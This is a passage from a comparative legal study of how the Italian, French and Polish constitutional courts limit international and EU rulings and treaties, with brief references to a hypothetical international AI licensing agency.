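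The effect on Italian legislation was narrow. A 1957 statute had given force to the United Nations Charter, including Article 94, which requires members to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice in cases to which they are parties. The Constitutional Court annulled this statute only so far as it obliged Italian judges to follow the 2012 judgment on war crimes and crimes against humanity. The rest of the statute stayed in force, and so did Italy's duty to obey the International Court of Justice in every other case. The Constitutional Court also annulled the 2013 provision on dismissing claims. It did not need to annul the customary rule on immunity because, in its view, that rule had never entered Italian law for crimes of this kind.

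### A compensation fund paid for by Italy

The Florence cases and similar ones could now go ahead, and some claimants tried to seize German property. Germany returned to the International Court of Justice on 29 April 2022. According to EAPIL's *Jurisdictional Immunities* (2022), Germany complained that Italian courts had decided claims against it in at least 15 proceedings, and asked the Court to declare that Italy was violating its immunity. It also requested urgent measures to stop the sale of German property in Rome.

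Völkerrechtsblog's *From Rome with Love* notes that Italy reacted within 24 hours. A decree created an Italian state fund for victims of crimes that German forces committed in Italy or against Italian citizens between September 1939 and May 1945. To be paid, victims or their heirs need a final judgment in a case started by 28 June 2023. In return, the decree ended all enforcement proceedings against Germany. A few days later, Germany withdrew its request for urgent measures but continued its main case.

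The creditors had lost the right to seize German assets, and a judge asked the Constitutional Court whether this again violated the right to a judge. In Judgment 159/2023 the Court held that it did not. As the Italian Constitutional Court (2023) explained in a press release, a state's immunity in enforcement proceedings is restricted and protects property that serves public functions, but not, for instance, commercial assets. The fund also gave the creditors another way to get their money. Golia reads the judgment as an example of a court shaping its arguments to reach a result it wants, in this case the end of a long diplomatic dispute.

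The judgment left the 2014 ruling in place, so Italian courts may still hear claims that the International Court of Justice says they must dismiss. Facchinetti (2024), in *Immunità dalle misure di esecuzione, Fondo di ristoro per le vittime*, considers foreign states' immunity from being sued the most important open question. She also notes that Greek victims, some of whom had obtained recognition of their Greek judgments in Italy, have no access to the fund.

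The Court of Cassation has since divided the creditors into two groups. In Order 460/2026, on a case brought by heirs of people massacred near Arezzo in 1944, it confirmed that awards for crimes in Italy or against Italians can be enforced only through the fund (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026). In Ruling no. 8785, however, it rejected an appeal by the German railway company Deutsche Bahn and let Greek creditors continue to pursue Germany's commercial assets in Italy, according to Castellaneta and Maciocchi's *Foreign victims of the Third Reich can execute sentences on German property*. The court reasoned that the state may end enforcement only for people whom the fund will pay instead.

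The International Court of Justice has not decided Germany's second case. By an order of 17 December 2024, it suspended the proceedings until one of the two governments gives notice (*The Court suspends the proceedings in the case pending notification*, 2024). In May 2025 the court's case page still listed the suspension as the latest step.

### Breach of international law or defence of a right

Judgment 238/2014 put Italy in breach of international law. Italy had undertaken to comply with the 2012 judgment, and a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own constitution. The Constitutional Court did not claim otherwise. It said its ruling affected only the Italian statute, not the validity of the international rule.

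The court argued that a right means little if nobody can invoke it before a judge. This argument is strongest on the facts of the case, because the victims had waited almost seventy years, Germany accepted that the crimes had happened, and no other court would hear their claims. Without the court's refusal there would probably have been no fund, because the threat to German property led both governments to act.

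But the victims did not get the claim against the responsible state that the judgment seemed to offer. Italian taxpayers pay for the fund. Biondo (2024), in *Una promessa di giustizia alle vittime di crimini di guerra*, describes the judgment as a promise of justice that the Italian legal system could not keep. Judgment 159/2023 also weakens the original reasoning, because if payment by Italy satisfies the right to a judge, Italy might have avoided the breach by setting up a fund in 2012.

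Another objection is to the example the judgment sets. In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court cited it when claiming a power to refuse judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The Italian judges had limited their refusal to one judgment and to the gravest crimes, but a court under political pressure can adopt the principle without the limits. The Italian judges also had no means of asking the International Court of Justice to reconsider. Bufalini (2017), in *Judgment 238/2014 and the importance of a constructive dialogue*, notes that opportunities for dialogue with that court are rare and the means poorer than those available in Europe. On balance, the refusal was defensible as a last resort for people with no other remedy, but it would be much harder to defend if an international body had offered the claimants a reasonable alternative.

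### Taricco: VAT fraud and limitation periods

In the second case, the Italian judges could consult the EU Court of Justice before ruling. Italian trials for value added tax (VAT) fraud are complicated, and the limitation period keeps running until the last appeal is over. Steps such as an indictment restart the period, but they generally cannot extend the total by more than a quarter, so a six-year period becomes seven and a half years at most. Many defendants therefore escaped punishment. According to EU Law Analysis (2017), an Italian court told the Court of Justice that impunity had become normal.

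Article 325 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges member states to fight VAT fraud effectively, because part of the VAT revenue goes to the EU. In *Taricco*, on 8 September 2015, the Court of Justice held that this article required Italian judges to ignore the limit on extending limitation periods if it prevented effective penalties for serious fraud "in a considerable number of cases", or if Italian law set longer periods for comparable fraud against Italy itself.

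Ten days later the Milan Court of Appeal asked the Constitutional Court whether this was constitutional, and the Court of Cassation asked the same in 2016. Both courts had defendants whom Italian law required them to release but *Taricco* required them to convict.

The Italian Constitutional Court's *Order No. 24 Year 2017* (2017) set out the conflict and referred the question back to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Italy treats limitation periods as part of substantive criminal law, like the definitions of offences and penalties, so Article 25 of its constitution requires a precise rule that was in force when the person acted. Some other countries treat them as procedure, which may change during a trial. The judges thought nobody could have foreseen from Article 325 that it would extend the period for prosecution. They also saw no way to determine how many cases are "considerable", so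 each judge would in effect be making criminal policy.

In its order, the court wrote that if EU law required a violation of the legality principle, it would have a duty to prevent this. But it suggested that the Court of Justice had not meant to require this, since *Taricco* had required national judges to respect the defendants' fundamental rights. It also argued that Italy was contesting only the direct use of EU law against defendants in criminal trials, not its meaning or precedence. Italy would remain liable to the EU for failing to punish the fraud.

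The Court of Justice of the European Union avoided a conflict with the Italian court in its *Judgment in Case C-42/17* of 5 December 2017. It held that Italian courts need not set aside the limitation rules if doing so conflicts with the principle that the law must define offences and penalties. It also excluded acts committed before 8 September 2015 and left national authorities to check whether the rule was precise enough. The Court relied on the EU's own version of the legality principle and did not answer the Italian court's broader question of whether EU law must yield to the supreme principles of a national constitution.

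All the acts in the two Italian cases dated from before September 2015, so the Constitutional Court could have decided them on that ground alone. In Judgment 115/2018, which the law firm Canestrini Lex has published in English, it also held that Italian courts may not apply the *Taricco* rule to later acts, because people must be able to learn from a written text what they can be punished for, and later case law cannot fix a text that was too vague from the start. The court declared the questions unfounded and annulled nothing, because the rule had never entered Italian law.

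Formally, both courts agreed, and the Italian judges stressed that EU law led to the same result. Tancredi (2017) observed before the final judgment that Italy had never in practice applied the counter-limits to EU law. Donini (2018) concludes that Judgment 115/2018 in effect did so for the first time, and Gallo (2018), in *La Corte costituzionale chiude la "saga Taricco"*, argues that the judgment bars every Italian judge from using the rule in future. Donini and Gallo are right about the substance, because the Italian court decided more than the Court of Justice's ruling required. It was also easy for the Court of Justice to retreat, because it could accept the Italian objection as a matter of EU law. It could not so easily have accepted an objection about the powers of the Italian parliament on that basis.

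### Rome and Karlsruhe compared

The Italian constitution expressly exempts only the republican form of the state from amendment, while the German eternity clause lists several principles. The Italian Constitutional Court has identified the other supreme principles case by case, which makes its review less predictable in theory. Daria de Pretis, writing as a member of the court, asked whether some of these principles are "more supreme" than others. In practice, the court has used this review against international rulings only to protect two individual rights, access to a judge and legality in criminal law. It has not drawn up a list of sensitive state functions like the German one.

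The two courts also differ on whether the protected core can give way to other interests. The German court does not weigh it against them. In 2014 the Italian court looked for a public interest that might outweigh the right to a judge, and rejected immunity because it sacrificed that right disproportionately. But in 2018 it treated the need for precise criminal law as an absolute bar.

Each constitutional court reserves the decision for itself, so an ordinary Italian judge may not set the international rule aside alone. Italy's treaty partners may learn of an objection only decades after ratification, but its effect is then limited, because the Italian court strikes down the approval act only to the extent that it gives effect to the offending rule. German identity review of an international body's later acts is similarly narrow. A whole approval act is most likely to be struck down in Germany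 before ratification, as happened with the patent court.

No Italian court has considered anything like the example agency, so its position in Italy is a matter of inference. If the agency refused a licence to a developer in Milan and no tribunal would hear the case, the developer would have a better chance in Italy than in Germany. The Italian judges would look at the developer's own case rather than the agency's general record. They might still find that a public interest in safety outweighs a commercial loss, which is a far less serious harm than deportation and slave labour. If Italy attached criminal penalties to unlicensed training, a published limit of 10^26 operations would probably be precise enough under the *Taricco* reasoning, but a ban on training runs that "pose a serious risk" probably would not.

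### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The court has recently restated the supreme principles without using them against an international body. Lupo (2026) highlights a passage on the republic's constitutional identity in Judgment 125/2025 that describes these principles as limits on constitutional amendment. The court did not need the passage to decide the case. According to LaPresse's *Consulta* (2026), the court's president, Giovanni Amoroso, repeated in his annual report in March 2026 that not even a constitutional law may alter the principles' essential content. Parliament therefore could not amend the constitution to let Italy join an international body if membership would breach such a principle.

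In everyday conflicts with EU law, the court has moved closer to the EU's position. Under *Granital* it left these conflicts to ordinary judges, but since 2024 it has also accepted cases with a "constitutional tone", meaning a link to constitutional interests or principles. Romboli's *Dalla "regola Granital" alla "nuova regola della 181"* (2026) traces this change up to Judgment 71/2026. Viganò defends the change, arguing that annulling a statute removes it for everyone, whereas an ordinary judge can set it aside only in a single case. He adds that the precedence of EU law is still not absolute, because the court reserves the right to apply the counter-limits.

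In Judgment 143/2026 of 23 July, the Constitutional Court applied a similar reservation to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In January 2025 Italy had arrested a Libyan police commander, known as Almasri, on an ICC warrant and flown him home two days later. TPI's *La Consulta mette una pietra tombale sul caso Almasri* (2026), an opinion article that welcomed the ruling, reports that the Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the government was free to decide whether to cooperate. It based the duty to cooperate on the ICC's founding treaty and on Articles 11 and 117 of the constitution. The justice minister must pass requests to the prosecutor general in Rome immediately. He may refuse only in exceptional cases, to protect overriding constitutional principles, and must give his reasons at once. Other state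 organs can then challenge the refusal before the Constitutional Court.

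## France: the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty

Unlike the Italian court, the French Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) reviews treaties before ratification. Under Article 54 of the constitution, it can require a constitutional amendment, but it does not decide whether France may join a treaty. The French limits' effect on a government therefore depends on which treaties need an amendment and how hard it is to pass one.

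### Review under Article 54

The Council has nine appointed members. The President of the Republic and the presidents of the two chambers choose three each. It publishes no dissenting opinions, and the minutes of its deliberations become public only after decades.

The political office-holders who can refer a treaty to the Constitutional Council may do so at any time before ratification, as Carcassonne notes in *Conseil Constitutionnel on the European Constitutional Treaty*. President Jacques Chirac referred the treaty establishing a constitution for Europe on 29 October 2004, the day it was signed, and the Council ruled three weeks later. Groups of sixty deputies or sixty senators gained this right in 1992. Before then, they could challenge only the bill authorising ratification, which they can still do.

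If nobody refers a treaty to the Constitutional Council, the Council usually does not review it. When a new treaty amends older ones, the Council takes into account what France has already accepted, because treaties in force bind the country. Earlier transfers of powers to the European Community were therefore largely safe from challenge when the Council examined the Maastricht Treaty.

### Three reasons to amend the constitution

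The starting point is permissive. In the preamble to the 1946 constitution, which still has constitutional force, France consents, subject to reciprocity, to the limitations of sovereignty needed to organise and defend peace. The Council reads this as permission to join permanent international organisations that can take decisions of their own. But under the formula in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Traité établissant une Constitution pour l'Europe* (2004), France must amend its constitution first if a treaty:

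- contains a clause that contradicts the constitution;
- calls into question rights and freedoms that the constitution guarantees;
- affects the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty.

Direct contradictions between a treaty and the constitution are the easiest to identify. The Maastricht Treaty gave EU citizens the right to vote in municipal elections wherever they lived in the Union. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 92-308 DC of 9 April 1992* (1992), this contradicted Article 3 of the constitution, which reserves such votes for French citizens. Municipal councillors help choose the Senate, which takes part in exercising national sovereignty. The Conseil accepted the treaty's provision letting EU citizens vote in France for the European Parliament, because that parliament is not a French institution.

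The ground concerning rights has rarely been decisive. In 1992 the Council was satisfied that the Court of Justice and the national courts would protect citizens' rights under the Maastricht Treaty.

The sovereignty ground is the hardest to predict, because no constitutional text defines the essential conditions. In 1985, when the Council approved a European protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime, it mentioned the state's duty to ensure respect for its institutions, the continuity of the nation's life and citizens' rights. Scholars took this for a definition, but as Aloupi shows in *The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'*, the Council did not consistently repeat these three elements in later decisions, and the minutes from 1985 suggest that it never meant to define anything.

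### Currency, visas and the loss of the veto

The Conseil constitutionnel first required a constitutional amendment on sovereignty grounds in its Maastricht decision. A single currency meant a single monetary and exchange-rate policy, run largely by an independent central bank. The Conseil held that this would deprive France of its own powers "in a matter which is vital to the exercise of national sovereignty".

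Visas raised a narrower problem. Under the treaty, ministers from the member states would decide together which foreigners needed a visa to enter the Community. Until the end of 1995 they had to be unanimous, except for emergency measures lasting up to six months. After that, a qualified majority would be enough. The Constitutional Council accepted the first arrangement and objected to the second. Only the voting rule differed, but the new rule would allow the other members to impose a visa policy that France had voted against.

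The Treaty of Amsterdam raised the same problem for asylum, immigration and border controls. After five years, governments could agree to switch to majority voting without another ratification in each country. In its decision of 31 December 1997 (97-394 DC), the Constitutional Council noted that it could not review the switch when it happened. It therefore required a constitutional amendment before France ratified the treaty, even though France could still have vetoed the switch.

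In 2004 the Council stated the rule more fully (2004-505 DC). Even where the EU already has a power, a new treaty requires a constitutional amendment if, in a field inherent to national sovereignty, it replaces unanimity with majority voting, gives decision-making power to the European Parliament, or takes away France's right to propose measures on its own. The Council applied the same reasoning to the Treaty of Lisbon in December 2007 (2007-560 DC).

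In its Maastricht judgment, the German court mainly considered the Bundestag's remaining powers as a whole, whereas the French Constitutional Council examines each sensitive field separately. A transfer of powers is therefore more likely to conflict with the constitution under the French test, but the conflict is much easier to resolve, since amending the constitution is enough.

### The International Criminal Court

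The most detailed French ruling on a body outside the EU concerns the International Criminal Court. A conference in Rome adopted the court's statute on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale (1999), the lower house of parliament. France signed it the next day. On 24 December, President Jacques Chirac and Prime Minister Lionel Jospin, who led opposing political camps, jointly asked the Constitutional Council whether France could ratify the statute.

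On 22 January 1999 (98-408 DC), the Council held that national sovereignty does not prevent France from helping to create a permanent court for the gravest crimes. It also waived the usual condition of reciprocity, because states must punish such crimes whether or not other parties keep their promises. It approved the safeguards for defendants, including precise definitions of the crimes, independent judges and a right of appeal, but found three conflicts with the Constitution.

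The first was a direct contradiction between the statute and the French constitution. Under Article 27, nobody escapes responsibility because of their office. The constitution, however, gave the President immunity for official acts except high treason, sent ministers to a special court and protected members of parliament from arrest.

The other two affected the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. The Hague court may normally take a case only if the national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so. The Council accepted both exceptions. A state that shields a suspect is evading its own treaty obligations, and the statute defines unwillingness by a closed list of objective criteria. But the Hague court could also take a case merely because a French amnesty or limitation period covered the crime. France might then have to arrest and hand over someone it could no longer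 prosecute under its own law, even though its courts were working properly and in good faith.

The last conflict concerned the prosecutor's investigations in France. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Traité portant statut de la Cour pénale internationale* (1999) treats three situations differently:

| What the statute allows | Who acts in France | The Council's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The court asks for a search, a seizure or the questioning of a witness | French authorities, under French procedure | No conflict |
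| The prosecutor investigates without the state's cooperation because no competent national authority is available | The prosecutor, with the judges' permission | No conflict |
| The prosecutor takes witness statements or inspects a public place although the national authorities are available | The prosecutor, without French authorities present | Amendment required |

Under the first arrangement, France could refuse to hand over documents that affect national security. The second applies only when the state can no longer respond. The third, in Article 99(4) of the statute, involves much milder acts than a search. Witnesses speak voluntarily, and the prosecutor must consult the state beforehand. The Council acknowledged that the measures involved no coercion, but held that "in the absence of special circumstances" the power to carry them out without the competent French judicial authorities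 could affect the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty.

The Conseil constitutionnel's English translation of this passage in *Decision no. 98-408 DC of 22 January 1999* (1999) may mislead readers. It describes the prosecutor acting alone "even where the national legal system is unavailable", but in the French text the Conseil objects to the power because it applies *outside* that situation.

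The Council explained this strict ruling only briefly. It did not say which special circumstances would justify investigators acting alone, or why consulting France beforehand was not enough. It is hard to see what France loses when a foreign official inspects a public square. A better argument for the ruling is that French authorities who are present can check that witnesses are speaking voluntarily and that investigators stay within their powers. On that view, their presence is a safeguard as well as a sign of sovereignty, and an international body can accept it with little difficulty. The decision is therefore an obvious precedent for any treaty that creates inspectors, including AI inspectors.

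In July 1999 France added one sentence to its constitution, Article 53-2, which allows the Republic to recognise the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court as provided for in the treaty signed on 18 July 1998. This sentence covered all three conflicts between the treaty and the constitution, so Parliament did not rewrite the articles on immunity or ban amnesties for these crimes. France ratified the treaty in June 2000.

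### A treaty without an exit

In 2005 President Chirac referred to the Constitutional Council two protocols banning the death penalty, which France had abolished in 1981. Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights bans it in all circumstances, including war, and allows no reservations. A 1989 United Nations protocol lets states make a reservation for the most serious military crimes in wartime.

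In its decision of 13 October 2005 (2005-524/525 DC), which the Sénat reprinted in a report, the Constitutional Council approved the stricter European protocol abolishing the death penalty but objected to the UN one. It held that a state affects the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty if it makes an irrevocable commitment in a field inherent to that sovereignty. States may withdraw from the European Convention and its protocols, but not from the UN protocol, which would have bound France even if an exceptional danger threatened the nation's existence. France could not have used the UN protocol's wartime reservation, which was open only to states that still had the death penalty in their law when they ratified.

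The government had expected this obstacle. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a minister explained that France had not signed the UN protocol because it could never withdraw from it. According to another answer from the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and the highest administrative court, had said in July 2004 that France would have to amend its constitution to join. In February 2007 parliament amended the constitution to ban death sentences. France joined the protocol later that year, almost 18 years after the United Nations had adopted it.

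The position is less clear when a treaty does not mention withdrawal. In 1991 the Council held that the lack of a withdrawal clause in the Schengen agreement on border controls was not in itself an abandonment of sovereignty. Aloupi sees an apparent contradiction with the 2005 ruling. The two decisions may be compatible if the Council thought France could still leave Schengen under general international law, but a clause allowing withdrawal avoids the uncertainty.

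### The fiscal compact and CETA

In Decision 2012-653 DC of 9 August 2012, the Council ruled on the fiscal compact, which obliges its members to keep their budgets close to balance. The Council considered that France had already accepted similar duties and was transferring no new powers over its budget. The difficulty was how the treaty would take effect in domestic law. Each state could adopt binding and permanent rules, preferably in the constitution, or make some other arrangement that would ensure compliance.

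Under the French constitution, parliament votes on the budget every year, so a permanent rule binding each budget would have required an amendment. The Constitutional Council found that the second option would not require one and would give the Court of Justice no power to judge the French constitution itself. Parliament passed an organic law, a special kind of statute that implements the constitution, and set up an independent council to monitor the budget. President François Hollande's government thus avoided a vote on an amendment.

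The Council reviewed CETA, the trade agreement that also came before courts in Germany and Ireland, at the request of more than sixty deputies. It applied all three grounds to the parts of the agreement that fell wholly or partly under national powers, rather than exclusively under EU powers. It found no conflict with the Constitution in its decision of 31 July 2017 (2017-749 DC). The investment tribunals could award compensation but could not annul French decisions, and the parties could terminate the agreement.

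For the parts of the agreement under exclusive EU powers, the Council asked only whether they called into question a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. It applied this much more lenient test because France had already transferred those powers.

### Constitutional identity in French law

In its decision of 27 July 2006 on a copyright statute (2006-540 DC), the Constitutional Council introduced a constitutional identity test for EU directives, which set results that member states must achieve through their own laws. The Council held that Article 88-1 of the constitution, which has provided for French membership of the EU since 1992, requires France to implement directives. But a directive may not conflict with a rule or principle inherent in France's constitutional identity unless the authority that amends the constitution has consented.

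This exception distinguishes the French concept from the German one, because France may give up part of its constitutional identity by amending its constitution. The constitution does forbid abolishing the republican form of government, but the Council held in 2003 that it has no power to review constitutional amendments.

The Council did not name any principle that belonged to this identity for 15 years, until its decision of 15 October 2021 in a case brought by Air France (2021-940 QPC). A statute based on an EU directive required airlines to fly back foreigners whom France had refused entry. Air France argued that the statute forced it to do police work, since it might have to restrain passengers who resisted.

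The Council held that the state may not delegate general police powers involving the use of public force to private parties. It derived this ban from Article 12 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, under which a public force exists for the benefit of all, and treated the ban as part of France's constitutional identity because EU law offers no equivalent protection. Air France still lost its case because public authorities alone decided to return a passenger and used any force needed, while the airline only provided transport.

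The identity test applies where EU law already governs the matter, and the one principle identified in 2021 concerns powers given to private companies, so the test will seldom help anyone who objects to an international body. The full test under Article 54 would apply to a new organisation outside the EU.

### What an amendment requires

Under Article 89 of the constitution, the National Assembly and the Senate must first pass an amendment in identical terms, each by a simple majority. The amendment then goes to a referendum. If the government proposed it, the President can instead send it to Congress, a joint sitting of both chambers, where it needs three-fifths of the votes cast (555 if all 577 deputies and 348 senators vote).

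The threshold is lower than the two-thirds of each chamber that Germany requires. But the Senate has an absolute veto at the first stage, which it does not have over ordinary statutes.

| Treaty | Date of decision | Main conflicts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht Treaty | April 1992 | Municipal voting, single currency, majority votes on visas | Amendment in June 1992 |
| Treaty of Amsterdam | December 1997 | Majority votes on asylum, immigration and borders | Amendment in January 1999 |
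| Statute of the International Criminal Court | January 1999 | Immunities, amnesties and limitation periods, prosecutor acting alone | Amendment in July 1999 |
| European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages | June 1999 | Special rights for groups of speakers | No amendment and no ratification |
| Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe | November 2004 | New EU powers, loss of vetoes | Amendment in March 2005, then rejection of the treaty by referendum |
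| UN protocol on the death penalty | October 2005 | No right to withdraw | Amendment in February 2007 |
| Treaty of Lisbon | December 2007 | New EU powers, loss of vetoes | Amendment in February 2008 |

### A signpost or a restraint

French lawyers sometimes compare the Council to a railway pointsman, who sends a treaty down the ordinary track or the constitutional one but does not stop it. Six of the seven conflicts in the table led to an amendment, which largely supports this view. So does Article 53-2, in which parliament only had to declare that France could join the court. Aloupi calls it somewhat hypocritical to proclaim the supremacy of a constitution that France revises whenever a new treaty requires it.

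She also thinks the Council has considerable power over foreign policy, because governments cannot tell in advance which fields it will regard as essential to sovereignty. Her criticism is fair about the choice of fields, because the Council has never explained why currency and visas count or offered criteria for adding to them. It is more consistent about the form of a commitment. As Aloupi observes, a treaty is more likely to pass if France keeps some freedom of action, such as a right to leave or an emergency exception, and if the Council can review any later step that goes further.

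The treaties that French governments delayed or adapted to are the strongest evidence that the test restrains them. France stayed out of the UN protocol for years after abolishing the death penalty, and in 2012 it chose the form of its budget rules to avoid needing a constitutional amendment. The need for an amendment can also block a treaty, as it did with the languages charter. Chirac refused to seek an amendment in 1999, and when Hollande's government proposed one in 2015, the Senate rejected it.

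When a treaty has broad support in both chambers, a finding of conflict by the Council therefore mainly shows that the constitution must be amended before ratification. When the chambers are divided, such a finding can block ratification, because the government can no longer rely on the National Assembly to overrule the Senate. A favourable ruling does not guarantee ratification. The Senate voted against CETA in March 2024, almost seven years after the Council had found nothing unconstitutional in it.

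## Poland and Hungary: sovereignty rulings and courts under political control

Unlike French review under Article 54, constitutional review in Poland and Hungary also covers treaties already in force. Both governments have used it during disputes with international courts. The resulting rulings use much of the German vocabulary of identity and transferred powers, but the judges who wrote them were far less independent of their governments than German judges.

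### The Polish judgments of 2005 and 2010

Article 90 of Poland's 1997 constitution lets the state delegate powers of its authorities to an international organisation "in relation to certain matters". Either parliament must consent, by a two-thirds vote in each chamber with at least half the members present, or voters must consent in a referendum. The article applies to any international organisation, so a transfer to a worldwide body needs the same approval as one to the EU.

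In June 2003, 77.45 per cent of voters approved Poland's accession to the EU. Three groups of deputies who opposed membership on the agreed terms then challenged the accession treaty. The Constitutional Tribunal upheld it without dissent on 11 May 2005 (K 18/04). According to the Tribunal's *Poland's Membership in the European Union* (2005), the words "certain matters" in the constitution forbid Poland to delegate all of a state body's powers, the powers that define that body's work, or powers over every matter in a given field. Poland also may not delegate so much that it can no longer function as a sovereign and democratic state.

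The Tribunal held that Poland's constitution ranks above EU law. If the two conflicted and no interpretation could reconcile them, Poland would have to amend its constitution, get EU law changed or leave the Union. EU legislation would lose its precedence if the EU's institutions had exceeded their powers in adopting it. But the Tribunal also held that it had no jurisdiction to review decisions of the Court of Justice directly.

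Five years later, groups of deputies and senators objected that the Lisbon Treaty let other governments outvote Poland and let the EU gain powers through simplified procedures. The Constitutional Tribunal upheld the treaty in its *Judgment of 24 November 2010* (K 32/09) and equated constitutional identity with the powers that Poland may never transfer. These include decisions on the constitution's fundamental principles and on human dignity, the power to amend the constitution, and the power to decide who holds which powers. The judges also said that Polish authorities must keep the final decision on matters that form the "essence of sovereignty": constitutional rules and their enforcement, the judiciary, the state's territory, the armed forces and public order.

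The Tribunal added that Poland must follow Article 90 again whenever the EU gains new powers, even without a new treaty, and that no body may extend its own powers. By inference, a Polish court could use this reasoning against the example agency if its board could lower the licensing threshold and the treaty set no limit. However, a later ruling suggests otherwise. In K 33/12, on the treaty change behind the euro rescue fund, the Tribunal accepted ratification without the special majority because it saw no transfer of powers. *Remarks on the understanding of Article 90 of the Polish Constitution* objects that most accession treaties might fail such a narrow test.

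### How the Tribunal changed hands

In October 2015 the outgoing Sejm, the lower house, elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal. Three of the seats would fall vacant during that Sejm's term and the other two during the next one. The national-conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) won the parliamentary election later that month. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new majority elected five others on 2 December. The next day the Tribunal held that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill the first three seats but not the other two. The three judges whom the old Sejm had lawfully elected never took office.

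A year later the Tribunal had to nominate candidates for its presidency. *Rule of law* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a meeting called for the same day, at which eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote because a colleague was absent. The candidates therefore lacked majority support, but Duda appointed one of them, Julia Przyłębska, as president.

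Marcin Romanowski, a former PiS deputy justice minister, disputes that the three PiS appointments were unlawful. In Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal*, he argues that the October election of judges was incomplete without the oath, so the new Sejm had to repeat the process. He adds that the Tribunal reviews legal rules and cannot annul individual appointments. His second argument is serious, but his first would let a President cancel parliament's choice of judges by declining to swear them in.

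### Against Luxembourg and Strasbourg

PiS governments then changed how Poland appoints and disciplines its other judges. In April 2020 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the disciplinary powers over judges held by the Supreme Court's new Disciplinary Chamber, because of doubts about the chamber's independence. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Defiance of EU Law by the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2023), a member of the chamber brought the case in which the Constitutional Tribunal considered whether Poland had to obey the order.

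A five-judge panel of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on 14 July 2021 (P 7/20) that the Court of Justice had exceeded the EU's powers by ordering interim measures on the organisation of Polish courts. *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) gives Poland's constitutional identity as a second ground for the ruling.

Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki brought the larger case. After the Court of Justice confirmed in March 2021 that Polish courts may examine whether the state appointed a judge lawfully, he asked the Tribunal whether the constitution allowed this. On 7 October 2021 (K 3/21), ten of twelve judges held that it did not. They declared parts of Articles 1, 2 and 19 of the EU Treaty unconstitutional to the extent that they let EU institutions act outside their powers, or let Polish courts bypass the constitution or review judicial appointments.

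According to the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's *Assessment of the conformity to the Polish Constitution of selected provisions* (2021), the majority reasoned that Poland had never given the EU power over how its courts are organised. Article 19 obliges member states to provide effective legal protection, but the judges held that this duty does not give the EU that power. The argument has some basis, since the EU cannot legislate on how a member state arranges its courts. The Court of Justice replies that states must still respect their EU obligations when they use powers they have kept. Its position is more convincing, because people can rely on EU law against their own government only if that government does not control the judges.

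The majority presented their ruling as a continuation of the 2005 judgment, which had drawn on German and Danish case law, but departed from it in important ways. They dismissed the choice between amending the constitution, changing EU law and leaving the Union as "academic rhetoric". They also threatened to review Court of Justice rulings directly and remove them from the Polish legal order, although the Tribunal had held in 2005 that it had no such jurisdiction. They saw no need to refer any question to the Court of Justice first.

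Three days later, 26 retired judges of the Tribunal, including ten of the fifteen who had decided the Lisbon case, published a rebuttal (Verfassungsblog, *Statement of Retired Judges of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*, 2021). They wrote that earlier judgments had already secured the constitution's supremacy, that defending judicial independence is different from organising courts, and that no other constitutional court had issued a similar ruling. The legal committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences also concluded that the Tribunal had exceeded its powers, according to the French Senate's *The Polish Constitutional Court and the European Union*.

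Poland's dispute with the European Court of Human Rights concerned the Constitutional Tribunal itself. In *Xero Flor* (May 2021), the Strasbourg court found that Poland had violated a company's right to a tribunal established by law, because one of the disputed judges had sat in its constitutional case. The Public Prosecutor-General, who was also the justice minister, applied to the Tribunal, which ruled in K 6/21 on 24 November 2021. It held that the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights was unconstitutional to the extent that it covered the Tribunal or let the Strasbourg court review the election of the Tribunal's judges (Verfassungsblog, *The Honest (though Embarrassing) Coming-out of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*, 2021).

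On 10 March 2022 (K 7/21), five judges extended this to the ordinary courts. They ruled that neither the Strasbourg court nor Polish courts could test Polish laws on the judiciary against Article 6, according to Euronews' *Polish court finds European Human Rights Convention incompatible with constitution* (2022). Agence Europe noted that in November the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, reported that Polish law did not fulfil the right to an independent tribunal. Poland remained bound by the Convention throughout.

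### The judgment of 18 December 2025

The European Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice in 2023 over the two rulings on EU law (C-448/23). After Donald Tusk's pro-European coalition replaced PiS that December, the government withdrew its defence and accepted every complaint. The Court still had to decide the case, and it upheld the action in full.

According to the Court of Justice, a state may not invoke constitutional identity to escape the values in Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which include the rule of law and judicial independence. Poland accepted those values when it chose to join. National courts also cannot decide for themselves how far the EU's powers extend. If they doubt that an EU act or a ruling by the Court of Justice stays within those powers, they may raise the doubt only by referring a question to that Court.

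The Court also held for the first time that the Tribunal is not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of the three appointments made in 2015 and the choice of its president in 2016. The Court did not settle whether Polish authorities may therefore ignore the Tribunal's decisions. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* regards this as a missed opportunity.

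Romanowski, a PiS politician, objects that the EU Court of Justice has given itself the power to set the limits of its own authority. The German judges had the same concern in 2020, and his party affiliation does not weaken it. The need for uniform EU law explains why the EU has a final interpreter, but not how anyone could correct that interpreter's mistakes without a treaty amendment, which every member state would have to ratify.

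### What it means for Karlsruhe

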